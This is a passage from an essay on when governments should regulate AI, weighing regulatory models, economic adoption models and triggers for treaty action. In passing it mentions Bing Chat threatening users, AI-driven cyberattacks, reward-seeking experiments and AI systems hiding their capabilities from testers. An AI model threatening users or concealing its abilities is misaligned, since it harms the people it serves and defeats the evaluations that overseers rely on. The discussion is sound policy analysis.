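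If the April test was a warning of these attacks, it came about five months before they increased. The connection is loose, though, because according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers used known weaknesses, widely available hacking software and cheap open models or illegally resold access. AI made them faster and more persistent and lowered their costs, but it didn't give them new kinds of attack. A skeptic who looked only for new capabilities would therefore find almost no marginal risk, but might find a lot by counting successful attacks. Judging by the dates, officials also took about two months to notice the rise, so anyone who waits for proof of harm should expect to get it after the harm has begun.

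Suppose, for illustration, that half of all warnings come at least one year before serious damage, a quarter at least two years before, an eighth at least three, and so on. A rule that takes 12 years to agree and enforce, as START did, would then almost never be in time. A rule that takes three years would be in time in 12.5 percent of cases, and one that takes six months in 71 percent. To reach the 61 percent in the waiting model, governments would have to finish within about eight and a half months.

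### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

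Skeptics usually emphasise how little anyone can foresee, while supporters of early rules emphasise how hard it is to change things later. Both are right, and open-weight AI makes later changes even harder, because a developer can't recall a published model the way a city can slowly rebuild its streets.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that people know too little about AI's risks partly because companies don't have to reveal them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Governments that wait for evidence before requiring disclosure may therefore never get that evidence.

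Casper and his co-authors therefore distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce information. They list 15, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the United States and Britain had each fully achieved only one of the 15, a government institute to study AI, and the European Union had achieved nine.

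This is a strong answer to those who, like Andreessen Horowitz, ask for evidence but oppose rules that would produce it. The paper is less convincing when it compares calls for evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. By the 1960s, researchers had data on many smokers who had died. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so people can honestly doubt that they will happen. Casper and his co-authors do warn against assuming that everyone who wants more evidence has the same motives.

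They say disclosure wouldn't automatically lead to heavier regulation, because people would still have to decide to go further after seeing the evidence. That won't reassure someone like Thiel, who worries about what a frightened public might choose. American process rules also wouldn't show whether China would keep a treaty.

### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Economists have studied whether it pays to go slowly while people learn. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the technology only if

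yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is coming, *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and *L* is what the sector would lose in that case.

If the yearly gain is 0.5, *λ* is 0.1, *η* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, the sector should adopt once *μ* falls below 10 percent. In a more dangerous sector, where *L* is 300, *μ* must fall to about 3 percent. If *μ* starts at 20 percent, each year without a disaster lowers it slightly, because a disaster that was coming might already have happened. If nothing else changes, *μ* falls to 10 percent after about 8 years and to 3 percent after about 20, so the safer sector adopts about 12 years before the more dangerous one.

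Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its future benefits are enormous, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Andreessen, who expects enormous benefits from AI, draws the opposite conclusion.

In July 2023, the Marginal Revolution post *Regulating Transformative Technologies* pointed readers to the paper, three months after Cowen had asked for a formal model. The paper doesn't meet his demand, because it assumes a chance of disaster instead of estimating one. Its model also has a single planner with no foreign rivals. A more worrying assumption for AI is that a coming disaster could strike in any year, so each year without one makes disaster seem less likely. If only much more capable systems are dangerous, safe years with weaker systems are very little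 evidence about the risk.

The economist Joshua Gans questions a different assumption, that people learn about harms at the same speed no matter how widely they use a technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that if people learn mainly through use, faster adoption is generally better because they discover problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger when people can reverse the decision to adopt. This is close to Thierer's argument about planes and cars. The reasoning works well for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, since a law firm can stop using it, but badly for a system that nobody can switch off.

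*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The company gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, and may know things the government doesn't. The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company can scale up in each period and changes as the government learns more.

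The speed limit works because the company is more eager to proceed than society is. If the company goes more slowly than the law allows, it probably has reason to expect bad news, and society benefits from its caution. Unlike a promise to stay strict whatever happens, the limit also gives a government no reason to abandon it later. This resembles Amodei's plan to limit the rate of progress without stopping it. But Koh and Sanguanmoo model one government and one company, so a limit that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would need a different analysis.

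### The case against acting early

The skeptics' best reply is that early rules preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them. Ball makes this argument about AI, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an example from another technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock also say that rules that made nuclear power too expensive have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

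An obsolete law on tape recorders does little harm. The nuclear example matters more because it shows that excessive caution can kill people without anyone noticing. Treaties are also harder to correct than laws, since every member may have to agree to a change. If cheaper training methods made a treaty's limits useless, a country that benefited from the old limits could block new ones.

Treaty drafters can reduce this problem. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would let the head of the new agency change the compute limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 countries approved it. That would keep the rules up to date, but it would give one official the kind of power that many libertarians fear. A rule that expires unless governments renew it is safer in this respect, though it might expire just when it is needed.

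Governments can repeal a bad rule, even if they do it late and after much harm, but they may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model. This difference favours early rules when the danger is extreme and permanent, and waiting when both the danger and the rule are moderate.

### Preparing powers before using them

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Governments would require companies to report risks, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models and secure them against theft. They could also pass "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock would support spending almost unlimited public money on this, because they think it would put very little burden on companies.

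Their main reason is that recruiting experts, setting up secure tests and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so governments that start only when the danger is obvious will probably finish too late. The Commerce Department's improvised ban on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, two months after their essay, is a good example of what they wanted to avoid.

Suppose, in the waiting model, that preparation cuts the time a rule takes from three years to six months. Under the earlier assumption about warnings, the chance of acting in time rises from 12.5 to 71 percent. If acting now costs 1 and preparation costs 0.1, waiting unprepared costs about 2.19 on average, while preparing and then waiting costs about 0.87. At that price, preparing is better than waiting unprepared if it raises the chance of acting in time by more than about 4 percentage points.

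Critics might say that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and want elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also left wider emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how governments can misuse them. Leaving these powers out makes the plan safer but slower, since a government with only days to respond would use them.

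Winter and Bullock wrote mainly about domestic law, and they oppose a treaty that would prohibit frontier AI development. But governments could apply the same idea to a treaty by agreeing now on a limit that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a trigger. A member could restore United Nations sanctions by reporting that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, and no other member could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used this power in August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that rivals can still dispute a trigger they accepted in advance.

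An AI trigger would need a test that already exists when a dangerous model appears. Suppose governments had agreed in April 2026 to require safety checks on any model that could break into a hardened network in at least half of its attempts. The institute would still have been building the test network for the next five months. When it was ready, two models passed the threshold the first time anyone tested them, so the trigger would have given no warning. A lower threshold, such as one success in 20, might give more warning but would cause more false alarms. Countries would also have to test models before their own companies or armies used them and let others check the results.

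The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft reject the approach of preparing a shutdown and waiting for clearer evidence, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. In the model, this objection implies that *q* will stay low whatever governments do. The hacking tests suggest otherwise for cyberattacks, where weaker abilities came before stronger ones and people could measure both. They are less reassuring about an AI system that hides what it can do.

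### Which evidence comes earliest

The skeptics ask for experimental results, market prices, or evidence of harm, dangerous capabilities or competent regulators. A capability test measures what a model can do. An experiment like the one on reward-seeking tests how training affects a model's behaviour, so it can reveal a problem while models are still too weak to do much damage.

| Evidence | How early it can arrive | Rating | Main weakness |
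|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | After the first damage, and officials may need months to notice it | Latest | Helps only if small harms come before serious ones |
| Capability | From days before release to several months before open models catch up | Late for a treaty, early enough for a prepared rule | Someone has to build a hard enough test first |
| Experiment | During training, possibly years before models are dangerous | Early | Results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones |
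| Price | Possibly years ahead, if investors or insurers foresee the danger | Early but unreliable | Prices also change for unrelated reasons |
| Competence | Years ahead, through trials and draft rules | Earliest | Gives no information about whether AI is dangerous |
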